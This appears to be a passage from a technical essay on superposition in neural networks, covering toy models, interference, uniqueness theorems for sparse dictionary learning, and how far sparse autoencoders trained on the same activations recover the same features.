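Now choose $N$ unit vectors at random. They form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $N(N-1)e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If $N$ is no larger than $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, this expected number is below one. The number of such pairs is always a whole number, so it can only average less than one if it is sometimes zero. Some set of about

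$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions must therefore have all its overlaps below $\varepsilon$.

For $d = 4096$, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ with overlaps below 0.2. Doubling the tolerated overlap multiplies the number by more than $10^{13}$, so a layer has no definite capacity until we specify an acceptable overlap, which matters for counting its vehicles. The formula gives only a lower bound, which can be far below the true maximum. At an overlap of 0.05 it guarantees about 13 directions, even though 4,096 perpendicular ones exist. The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be, since some pair among $N$ unit vectors must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$. For 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.014, so the best arrangement could have much smaller overlaps than 0.1.

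### Interference

Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its value, so that the activation vector is $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$. Projecting $h$ onto $w_i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. If the directions are random, each overlap averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With $k$ other features active at value 1, the typical interference is therefore about $\sqrt{k/d}$, the order of magnitude that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *The Ball and the Box*. For $k = 64$ and $d = 4096$ it is 0.125, which is small compared with a feature value of 1. If all 64 overlaps were instead 0.1 with the same sign, nothing would cancel and the interference would be 6.4.

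Small overlaps between pairs of directions don't guarantee that we can recover the features from a sum of many directions. Suppose 64 features are active, so the typical error in a reading is 0.125, and we count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. An absent feature is then counted only if the interference is more than four times its typical size, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. With 28,000 features, that is roughly one false detection per activation vector. With $6 \times 10^{17}$ features, it is about $2 \times 10^{13}$, so the larger capacity is useless if we read 64 active features this way.

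A better decoder can recover more features from a vector of the same width. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. A procedure that searches for a sparse combination matching the vector needs a width that grows only about as fast as $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. However, the next layer of a network is much more like a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity than like a search procedure. A feature that only a search can recover may therefore be present in the vector but unavailable to the network. On theories of content that require a system to use the information in its vehicles, the feature's presence in the vector is not enough for the network to represent it.

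### The toy model

The idea that one pattern of activation can be a sum of several representations goes back at least to Smolensky (1990). Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use his definition, which a network satisfies if its representation of "A and B" is its representation of A plus its representation of B. They tested an image model and found that the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the result, and the pixels don't add up in the same way. But a network can add representations like this without having more features than dimensions.

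*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce the packing as well. Its model compresses a list $x$ of $N$ feature values into $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

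$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

Without the ReLU, the model represents the $d$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are usually active. But when the features are sparse, it represents additional features in overlapping directions. In a model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first as sparsity increased.

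The case of two features in one dimension shows why. The model can store them as opposites, with $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ then stands for the first feature and a negative $h$ for the second, and the ReLU removes the false negative reading on the other feature. Decoding fails only when both features are active. To simplify, let each feature be 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Dropping the second costs $Ip$ on average, dropping the first costs $p$, and storing them as opposites costs $(1+I)p^2$, since both are lost when both are active. Opposites are therefore the best of the three when

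$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

Each of the two features must be active less than half the time if they are equally important, and less than one-eleventh of the time if one is ten times as important as the other.

At this boundary the best $W$ jumps directly from $[1, 0]$ or $[0, 1]$ to $[1, -1]$. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a phase change. Its experiment varied the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten models at each combination of importance and sparsity. The results fell into three regions with sharp boundaries. Depending on the region, the model ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it its own dimension.

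To measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself, *Toy Models of Superposition* defines its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and each member of an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/2$. The values for all the features can't add up to more than $d$. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The shapes may well be peculiar to this model, since a toy model with a different loss tends to put its features into one large overlapping block. The measure also describes only the arrangement of the directions, and a feature could have a high dimensionality without having any effect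 on later layers.

When two features always occur together and dimensions are scarce, the toy model stores their sum as a single direction and discards their difference. In an experiment with three such pairs, the features in each pair had separate but neighbouring directions when they were very sparse, and merged as they became more frequent. So when an SAE learns a compound feature such as blue square, it may sometimes match what the network has done. If blue things were nearly always square in the training data, a network short of dimensions might have a vehicle for blue square and none for blue.

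Two networks can store the same features but pack them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy models on 64 features, changing only the seed. For the features that both models represented, almost no neuron in one model had a close match in the other. They then trained an SAE on each model and compared latents instead of neurons. The match improved greatly for models with 16 or 32 neurons and was nearly perfect at 32, but it got worse at 8, where the two models had few features in common. This is some evidence against the complaint that networks with the same information have nothing in common, at least for small networks whose features the experimenters chose.

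### The pentagon

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the toy model arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. The directions, numbered $w_1$ to $w_5$ in order, are 72 degrees apart and are treated here as unit vectors. (Their trained lengths differ slightly from one, but all by the same factor.) Neighbours overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$ and non-neighbours by $\cos 144° = -0.809$. Each feature has dimensionality $1/(1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2) = 0.4$, so the five together use exactly two dimensions.

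Suppose that features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, so their sum lies halfway between them, along $w_2$, and has length $2\cos 72°$:

$$w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$$

The equation is exact except that 0.618 is rounded from $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$. An input with features 1 and 3 at value 1 therefore produces the same activation vector as an input with only feature 2 at value 0.618. Unequal values can also be ambiguous. If features 1 and 3 have values 1 and 0.6, the vector equals $0.4\,w_1 + 0.371\,w_2$, which is also the vector for features 1 and 2 at values 0.4 and 0.371. Similarly, in a triangle of directions, all three features at equal strength add up to zero, as if none were active.

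The pentagon gives two descriptions of the same vector with a single, correct dictionary, whereas the blue square's two descriptions came from two dictionaries. So even someone who knew the network's true directions could not always tell from the vector which features were present. An SAE with these five directions would use feature 2, because the penalty is $0.618\lambda$ for that description and $2\lambda$ for the other. The toy model's own decoder also favours feature 2. Before the bias, its outputs are 0.618 for feature 2, 0.191 for each of features 1 and 3, and −0.5 for each of the remaining two, which the ReLU sets to zero. Favouring a single feature usually works well, because inputs with exactly one active feature are 19 times as common as inputs with just two non-neighbours active.

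When features 1 and 3 are present, we could say either that the layer misrepresents the input as containing feature 2, or that it represents features 1 and 3 and the decoder decodes them incorrectly. The vector doesn't determine which description is right, and later layers can't respond differently to this input and one containing feature 2, because they receive the same two numbers for both. Two dimensions are an extreme case, though. If the overlaps between features are small enough and few enough features are active at once, no vector has two such descriptions.

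### Computing with packed features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network with 100 inputs and 40 hidden neurons learned to output the absolute value of each input. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between features and represented more features than it had neurons.

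In a smaller example, one neuron had input weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features and output weights of 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds a correct 1 to the first output and a false 4 to the second. When the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, which adds a correct 1 to the second output and a false 1/4 to the first. Only the first feature therefore causes a large error. Another neuron cancels this error by strongly suppressing the second output when the first feature is active, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

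Computing with features takes far more dimensions than storing them. Storing $M$ features takes only about $\log M$ dimensions if few are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers networks that must output the ANDs of $M$ given pairs of features in any order a user specifies. Specifying one of the $M!$ orders takes about $M \log M$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $n$ has about $n^2$ weights, which hold about $n^2$ bits at fixed precision, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{M \log M}$. The paper also constructs networks with about $\sqrt{M}\log M$ neurons that do the task exactly when at most two input features are active. The lower bound applies to a design that can handle every order, and a single fixed task may need fewer neurons.

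Errors can also build up in computations with many steps. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions for a network of width $d$. One uses approximate linear readouts, with correction layers in between, and can imitate circuits of width about $d^{3/2}$. The other applies a threshold after each stage and has a capacity of nearly $d^2$. For $d = 4096$, these figures are about 260,000 and 17 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with the $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions that fit at an overlap of 0.2.

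Li and colleagues obtain sharper limits for a single step. They store $N$ features in random directions, activate $k$ of them, and compute the AND of every pair. Each output unit adds the readings of two features and fires if the total exceeds a threshold such as 1.5. If $\log k$ is small compared with $\log N$, the stored vector needs a width of about $16k\log N$ for the expected number of wrong outputs to vanish. It needs only half that width for all the outputs to be correct with high probability. The requirements differ because the units share readings, so one unusually bad reading can make many outputs wrong at once. These failures are rare, but they considerably raise the average number of wrong outputs. Choosing the best threshold lowers the two widths to $4k\log N$ and $2k\log N$.

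For 28,000 features with 64 active, $\log k$ is not small, and their fuller formulas give widths of roughly 11,000 to 15,000. Their adjustment for finite sizes lowers the smallest width to about 7,000. A vector of 4,096 numbers is therefore too narrow for computing all the pairwise ANDs of these features in this way, though it can almost store the features with a simple readout. These widths exclude the output units, which would number about 392 million.

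Training doesn't necessarily find these constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy network trained on the pairwise AND problem, whereas the theoretical constructions are sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a disputed case in which Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network apparently computed in superposition, because it did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the design had added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

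*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) repeated the experiment without the mixture. Trained on squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without sharing. The exponent matters because it changes how much small errors add to the loss. An error of 0.2 adds 0.04 when squared but only 0.0016 when raised to the fourth power, while a complete miss, an error of 1, adds 1 either way.

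In the trained network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's pattern of activation onto a second feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. So a feature can have a movable vehicle with its own effects, even though it shares all its neurons with other features. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that distributed representations could have separate causal roles. This result is a small counterexample, though its vehicles carry only feature values and not propositions.

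A decoder may also find computed features that the network never uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random layers make the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Finding "blue and square" in a layer therefore doesn't show that training put the feature there.

### Large language models

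The best direct evidence of packing in large models comes from their output layers, which have one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/d$ as the width $d$ increased. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly as $1/d^{0.91}$, close to the $1/d$ scaling in toy models that represent all their features in superposition. Liu and colleagues conclude that large language models are strongly superposed.

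An output layer with a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens can't give them all perpendicular vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so unless the model ignores most of them, their vectors must overlap. The $1/d$ pattern is less informative, because random vectors show it too. The match in the loss is more interesting, but models also change in other ways as they get wider, including in depth, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of width and depth.

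It is harder to show that the middle layers are superposed, because nobody has a list of their features to compare with the number of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes estimating the number of features from an SAE. It measures how activation is distributed over the SAE's latents and takes $e^H$ as the effective number of features, where $H$ is the entropy of that distribution. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Five equally active features in two neurons give 2.5, which agrees with the pentagon's 0.4 dimensions per feature. We know that the pentagon has five features, but in a language model the estimate depends on which latents the SAE has. An SAE with separate latents for blue and square could give a different degree of superposition for the same layer than an SAE with one latent for blue square.

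## When a sparse decomposition of activations is unique

If a layer's activation vectors had only one sparse decomposition, two SAEs could not both be right about the layer and still disagree about how many features it represents. Uniqueness can fail in two ways. A vector may have two codes in the same dictionary, like some of the vectors in the pentagon, or two dictionaries may reproduce the same vectors, as in the blue square example. Mathematicians have proved that certain conditions rule out both failures. But the proofs assume that each vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, which may not be true of a language model's activations.

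### One dictionary, two codes

Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be $m$ directions of length one, and let $h = Az$, where the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero numbers. The mutual coherence of the dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j|$$

Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the classical condition. No vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active entries if

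$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

To see why, suppose that $z$ and $z'$ are two different such codes for the same vector. Then $A(z - z') = 0$, so a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions is zero, with every weight nonzero. Let $l$ be the number of directions in this sum, let $c_i$ be their weights, and let $c_1$ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with $a_1$ gives $c_1 = -\sum_{i>1} c_i\,(a_i \cdot a_1)$. The right-hand side is at most $(l-1)\mu|c_1|$ in absolute value, so $l$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. If $2k < 1 + 1/\mu$, no such sum exists, so the two codes must be the same.

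In the pentagon the largest overlap is 0.809, so the threshold is 1.12 and the condition guarantees uniqueness only for $k = 1$. Uniqueness does fail at $k = 2$, since features 1 and 3 together can produce the same vector as feature 2 alone. Even for $k = 1$, identifying the input's feature from the code requires assuming that only one was active.

For larger layers, coherence gives weak guarantees. If 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps of up to 0.1, the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to 5 active entries. Even if coherence were as low as the Welch bound permits, the limit would be 35. A sharper condition uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Codes with $k$ active entries are unique exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$. Directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution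 almost surely have a spark of $d + 1$, which in 4,096 dimensions allows 2,048 active entries. The coherence limit is so much lower because it is calculated as if every overlap were as large as the largest one. But coherence is easier to compute, as Lu points out, because it only requires comparing pairs of directions, whereas the spark requires searching through sets of them.

The spark has a drawback of its own, because it ignores near misses. Two very different codes might produce vectors that differ by a billionth, and in practice nobody could tell them apart. A useful guarantee needs a margin, such as a constant $\gamma > 0$ with

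$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero numbers. A dictionary that satisfies this is well-conditioned in the sense used below. If two codes both reproduce $h$ to within $\varepsilon$, they can then differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$.

### Learning the dictionary from the data

When the dictionary is also unknown, some ambiguity is unavoidable, because one can always reorder the directions, or rescale one and adjust its coefficients to compensate. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when these are the only changes that leave the data the same. They assume that a dictionary $A$ with $m$ directions produced the data from codes with at most $k$ active entries, and that no vector has two such codes. They then consider a second dictionary $B$ that also has $m$ directions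 and produces the same data using at most $k$ of them at a time.

In the easy case, $k = 1$, suppose the data contain each direction of $A$ once, by itself. The rival must reproduce each of these $m$ vectors by rescaling a single entry. No two of the vectors are parallel, so each needs a different entry, and each of the rival's $m$ entries is therefore a rescaled direction of $A$.

With larger $k$, the directions can be found where subspaces intersect. Suppose that red, blue, square and circle have perpendicular directions, and that the strengths of colour and shape vary independently. Pictures of red squares then fill part of one plane, and pictures of red circles fill part of another. The two planes meet only along the direction for red. Another dictionary with four entries can't use a separate pair for every plane, so it has to reuse entries, and an entry can serve two planes only if it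 lies where they meet. Hillar and Sommer prove more generally that if every combination of $k$ features occurs $k + 1$ times with random strengths, the dictionary is almost surely unique. With four features taken two at a time, 18 vectors are enough, though some of them must combine red with blue.

The required number of vectors is $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$, which is about $10^{98}$ for 4,096 features with 40 active. By comparison, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of that size on 512 million tokens of text. That many vectors are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with fewer samples than their theorems require. But nobody can apply the theorem itself to an SAE of realistic size.

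The theorem also implies that a correct dictionary need not look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which patches of natural images were compressed with a random matrix to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns found by training on uncompressed images. So whether a human can make sense of a dictionary's entries is not a good test of whether the dictionary is correct.

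### The red square

Let red be the direction $(1,0)$ and square the direction $(0,1)$, so that a red square is $(1,1)$. As with the blue square, "red plus square" and a single entry for red square both reproduce the activation exactly. The single entry has the lower penalty, 1.41 against 2 (omitting the factor $\lambda$). We can use the uniqueness results to say which further data would distinguish the two dictionaries.

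Adding pictures of red circles, blue squares and blue circles isn't enough to identify the colour and shape directions if colour and shape always have equal strength. A dictionary with one entry for each of the four combinations is then the same size as one with entries for two colours and two shapes, but it is sparser by any measure because it uses one entry per picture instead of two. If the strengths vary independently, however, a picture whose colour is stronger than its shape doesn't lie along the direction of any of the four combinations. The pictures of each combination fill out a plane, and these planes meet along the colour and shape directions.

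SAE training might still not find those directions. Suppose each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, and compare the four-entry dictionary of colours and shapes with an eight-entry dictionary that also has the four compounds. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape a smaller strength $b$, the larger dictionary can use the compound for the part they share and the colour for the rest, which gives a penalty of $(a - b) + \sqrt{2}\,b$ instead of $a + b$. The larger dictionary's average penalty is about 0.80 instead of 1, and it also never uses more than two entries. The uniqueness theorems for well-conditioned dictionaries exclude it, because its entry for red square is a combination of its entries for red and square, but the SAE's loss has no term that does so.

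A blog post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested a similar case. A toy model stored two colours as opposites along one axis of a plane and two shapes as opposites along the other. When the two strengths were always equal, five SAEs trained on the model's activations mostly learned diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as red square. Only one of the five learned any direction for an individual colour or shape. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. This is consistent with the argument about planes, because here all the activations lie in a single plane, and many different pairs of directions can reach any point in it with two active entries. For independent, uniform strengths, the average penalty is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the axes, so the penalty slightly favoured the diagonals.

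The comments on the post include a dispute about whether the SAEs had failed. One commenter called the result a success because the training data contained no trace of the directions the experimenters intended. The post's author accepted a related criticism and conceded that the true features of the data with equal strengths were not the intended ones. The concession seems right for that data. If colour and shape never vary separately, "red" and "square" are the experimenter's names for parts of the input, and the activations give no reason to prefer them to "red square".

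Demian Till argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that a penalty weight $\lambda$ low enough to discourage compounds may also be too low to keep the code sparse, so there may be no weight that works.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem that also covers alternative dictionaries of other sizes. They assume a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which there is a well-conditioned dictionary $A$ with $M$ directions and a function $z$ that assigns each input $x$ a nonnegative code with at most $K$ active entries, such that the activation vector is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$. They call these directions and their values atomic. The theorem also requires the features to be rich, meaning that for every set of $K$ features, some inputs activate only features from that set, in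 proportions so varied that their codes don't all fit in finitely many subspaces of dimension less than $K$. If $K = 2$, for instance, the codes for each pair of features must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin.

A rival dictionary of $m$ entries that uses at most $k$ at a time is efficient if any one of these holds:

- It has the same size and the same limit, so $m = M$ and $k = K$.
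- It uses fewer entries at a time, so $k < K$.
- It is smaller and uses less than twice as many at a time, so $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

According to the theorem, the only efficient well-conditioned dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly is the atomic one, up to the order of its entries. A dictionary with even one entry fewer must therefore use at least $2K$ entries for some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person also needs a word such as "nosidewalk", and so uses two words instead of just "tree".

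The proof begins with richness, which ensures that no finite number of smaller subspaces can cover the inputs for a given set of $K$ atoms. The rival has finitely many sets of $k$ entries, each spanning a subspace, so one of these subspaces must contain the whole span of those atoms. That span has $K$ dimensions, so $k$ is at least $K$. If $k = K$, the two spans are equal, and intersecting the spans of different sets of atoms gives the individual directions, as with the red squares and red circles.

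Suppose instead that the rival has fewer than $M$ entries and never uses as many as $2K$. Link each atom to the rival entries needed to reproduce it. Any $K$ atoms lie in the span of a single set of $k$ entries, so together they are linked to at most $2K - 1$ entries. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, so it is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. Peng and colleagues use these two facts to show that a group of any size is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, one can then pair every atom with a different linked entry. The rival therefore has at least $M$ entries, which contradicts the assumption.

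Efficiency doesn't cover dictionaries that have more than $M$ entries and use $K$ at a time, but the argument from intersections still applies to them because it doesn't depend on a dictionary's size. If the larger dictionary is well-conditioned, it must contain all the atoms, and its other entries are never active.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their theorem to argue against the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis implies a single decomposition, and SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features, then perhaps the hypothesis is false. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real SAEs, which are probably much smaller than $M$ and never reconstruct activations exactly. A further theorem, the recovery principle, addresses what these SAEs should have in common.

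Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. The tail mass $T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$ adds up the probabilities of all atoms after the first $m$. The recovery principle says that a dictionary of $m$ entries recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some entry points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary need only have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. As $m$ grows, the tail shrinks, and the list of recovered atoms extends from the most common towards the rarer ones.

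If the probability of the $i$th atom falls as $1/i^2$, then, ignoring constants, the guarantee covers only $\sqrt{m}$ of the atoms in a dictionary of $m$ entries. That is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 entries and about 360 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on simulated data recover a much larger share, and they report encouraging tests on two embedding models.

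The recovery principle assumes less than the uniqueness theorem in one respect, because it doesn't need every combination of $K$ features to occur. For any two features, it is enough that each sometimes occurs without the other and that their strengths vary somewhat. This matters because many features exclude each other. If no input is both red all over and blue all over, the features aren't rich in the sense of the uniqueness theorem, but the recovery principle may still apply.

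### Features that always occur together

Neither theorem can separate two features that never occur apart. If they always have equal strength $s$, they contribute only $s(a_1 + a_2)$ to the activation vector, and any two directions with the same sum would have produced the same data. If their strengths vary independently, the data reveal the plane that contains $a_1$ and $a_2$. But a rival decomposition can use two other directions in the plane, just outside the original pair, and describe every vector with two nonnegative values. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A researcher would need inputs in which one feature occurs alone, or would have to change the activation along one direction and see whether later layers respond to it separately.

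The situation is better when the dependence runs in only one direction. Suppose that a feature for pets is active whenever a feature for dogs is, but not the other way round. Writing $p$ and $q$ for the two directions and $x$ and $y$ for their values, we have

$$x\,p + y\,q = (x + \lambda y)\,p + y\,(q - \lambda p)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$ (which here has nothing to do with the penalty weight). The direction for dogs is therefore ambiguous, because one can subtract any amount of the pet direction from it. However, both descriptions have a feature that is active for all pets and another that is active for dogs only. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies of this kind, which guarantees when each feature is active but not its exact direction. If we identify a vehicle by the inputs on which it occurs, the two descriptions agree about the vehicles, whereas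 they disagree if we identify it by its direction.

### Stability without true features

Nelson and colleagues ask whether two training runs on the same distribution would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the entries. This question doesn't assume that there are true features to recover. They separate the two requirements because the dictionary can be stable even when the codes are not. They prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different entries on some inputs. The pentagon's ambiguous vectors show how this is possible.

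Their main theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs for the same activations must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. Both SAEs must have a small reconstruction error on almost every input. Their dictionaries must be well-conditioned, but only for the combinations of entries that two actual inputs use between them. These combinations must be varied enough that any entry is sometimes the only one two inputs share, and that any two entries sometimes appear in separate inputs that share no entries. Finally, the strengths of the entries in the codes must vary. Under these conditions, the differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

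Pictures with one colour and one shape meet the condition on combinations. A red square and a red circle share only red, and a red circle and a blue square share nothing. So this theorem, like the recovery principle, can hold for features that exclude each other. It is stated without reference to true features, but the reconstruction error depends on them. An SAE can have zero error only if the activations really are sums of a few directions, and its dictionary would then be a list of such directions.

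Even when the data have a known sparse decomposition, an ordinary SAE may not find it. Nelson and colleagues generated vectors of 768 numbers from 4,096 random directions and trained standard SAEs on them with different seeds. Under the best matching of entries between two runs, the average cosine similarity was only 0.606, partly because the data contained negative values, which a standard SAE can't produce. Allowing negative values raised the similarity to 0.935, but the squared reconstruction error was still 0.318. An SAE with a five-step encoder, trained also to keep its dictionary well-conditioned, reached a similarity of 0.999 and an error of 0.001. Much of the instability in this experiment therefore came from the standard SAE and not from ambiguity in the data.

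### Do language models meet the conditions?

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues write in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that SAEs should be able to recover a model's true features as long as the active features are sparse and linearly represented. The uniqueness theorems assume more than this, and each of their assumptions is open to doubt.

The assumption of exact sparsity is the clearest problem. In an SAE with 40 active entries on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues measured squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179 for vectors of length one. The part the SAE leaves out is therefore typically about 40 percent as long as the vector. This remainder could consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would capture, in which case the recovery principle still applies. It could also be dense, with no sparse description. The stability theorem guarantees agreement between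 two SAEs only in the limit of small errors, so it doesn't determine how closely they must agree when the errors are this large.

Richness can't hold literally either, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many vectors always lie on finitely many lines. This idealisation is harmless by itself, since a large enough finite sample can also determine a dictionary. A more serious problem is that some features may occur together in every text that anyone trains on. Whether they do depends on the choice of texts, so the same network's activations could have a unique decomposition for one collection of texts and not for another.

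The theorems also assume that the sparsity level $K$ is known. An SAE limited to one active entry per picture does best with compounds such as red square, even if allowing two would uniquely identify the colours and shapes in the same data. If the SAE may use more than $K$ entries, the uniqueness theorem no longer rules out every alternative dictionary of the same size, and at $2K$ it no longer rules out smaller ones. Nobody knows $K$ for a language model. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues allowed between 32 and 128 active entries depending on the size of the SAE, although their theory uses a single value for all sizes. Their simulations suggest that the choice matters but needn't be exact.

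Finally, the theorems assume that each feature is one direction with a variable strength. A feature that occupied a plane would look the same as two features that always occur together with independent strengths. The data could determine the plane, but any choice of two directions within it would be arbitrary.

All of this assumes that features of the required kind exist. Peng and colleagues state that their uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. If a model's activations varied smoothly in every dimension, an SAE would still learn a dictionary and reconstruct part of each vector, but there would be no atomic features for the dictionary's entries to match.

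## What changes when the dictionary is trained again or made larger

The uniqueness theorems describe ideal dictionaries. A more direct test of SAEs is to train several on the same activations and compare them. If latents are a good guide to a network's vehicles, they shouldn't depend much on the random initialization or the number of latents the researcher chose.

### A different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

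Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. (Cosine similarity is the overlap of two directions after rescaling both to length one.) They ran it once on the encoder's patterns and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared by this standard, and 30% were for SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

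They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each other SAE, only about 1% would lack one in all eight. So latents differ widely in how reliably they recur.

Many of the latents without partners still look meaningful. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that a latent will reappear.

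Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between training runs to the loss having many local optima, with different starting points leading to different ones. If they are right, the activations could still have a unique best dictionary that training fails to find. This happened in the simulation by Nelson and colleagues, where standard SAEs learned different dictionaries from data that had a known one.

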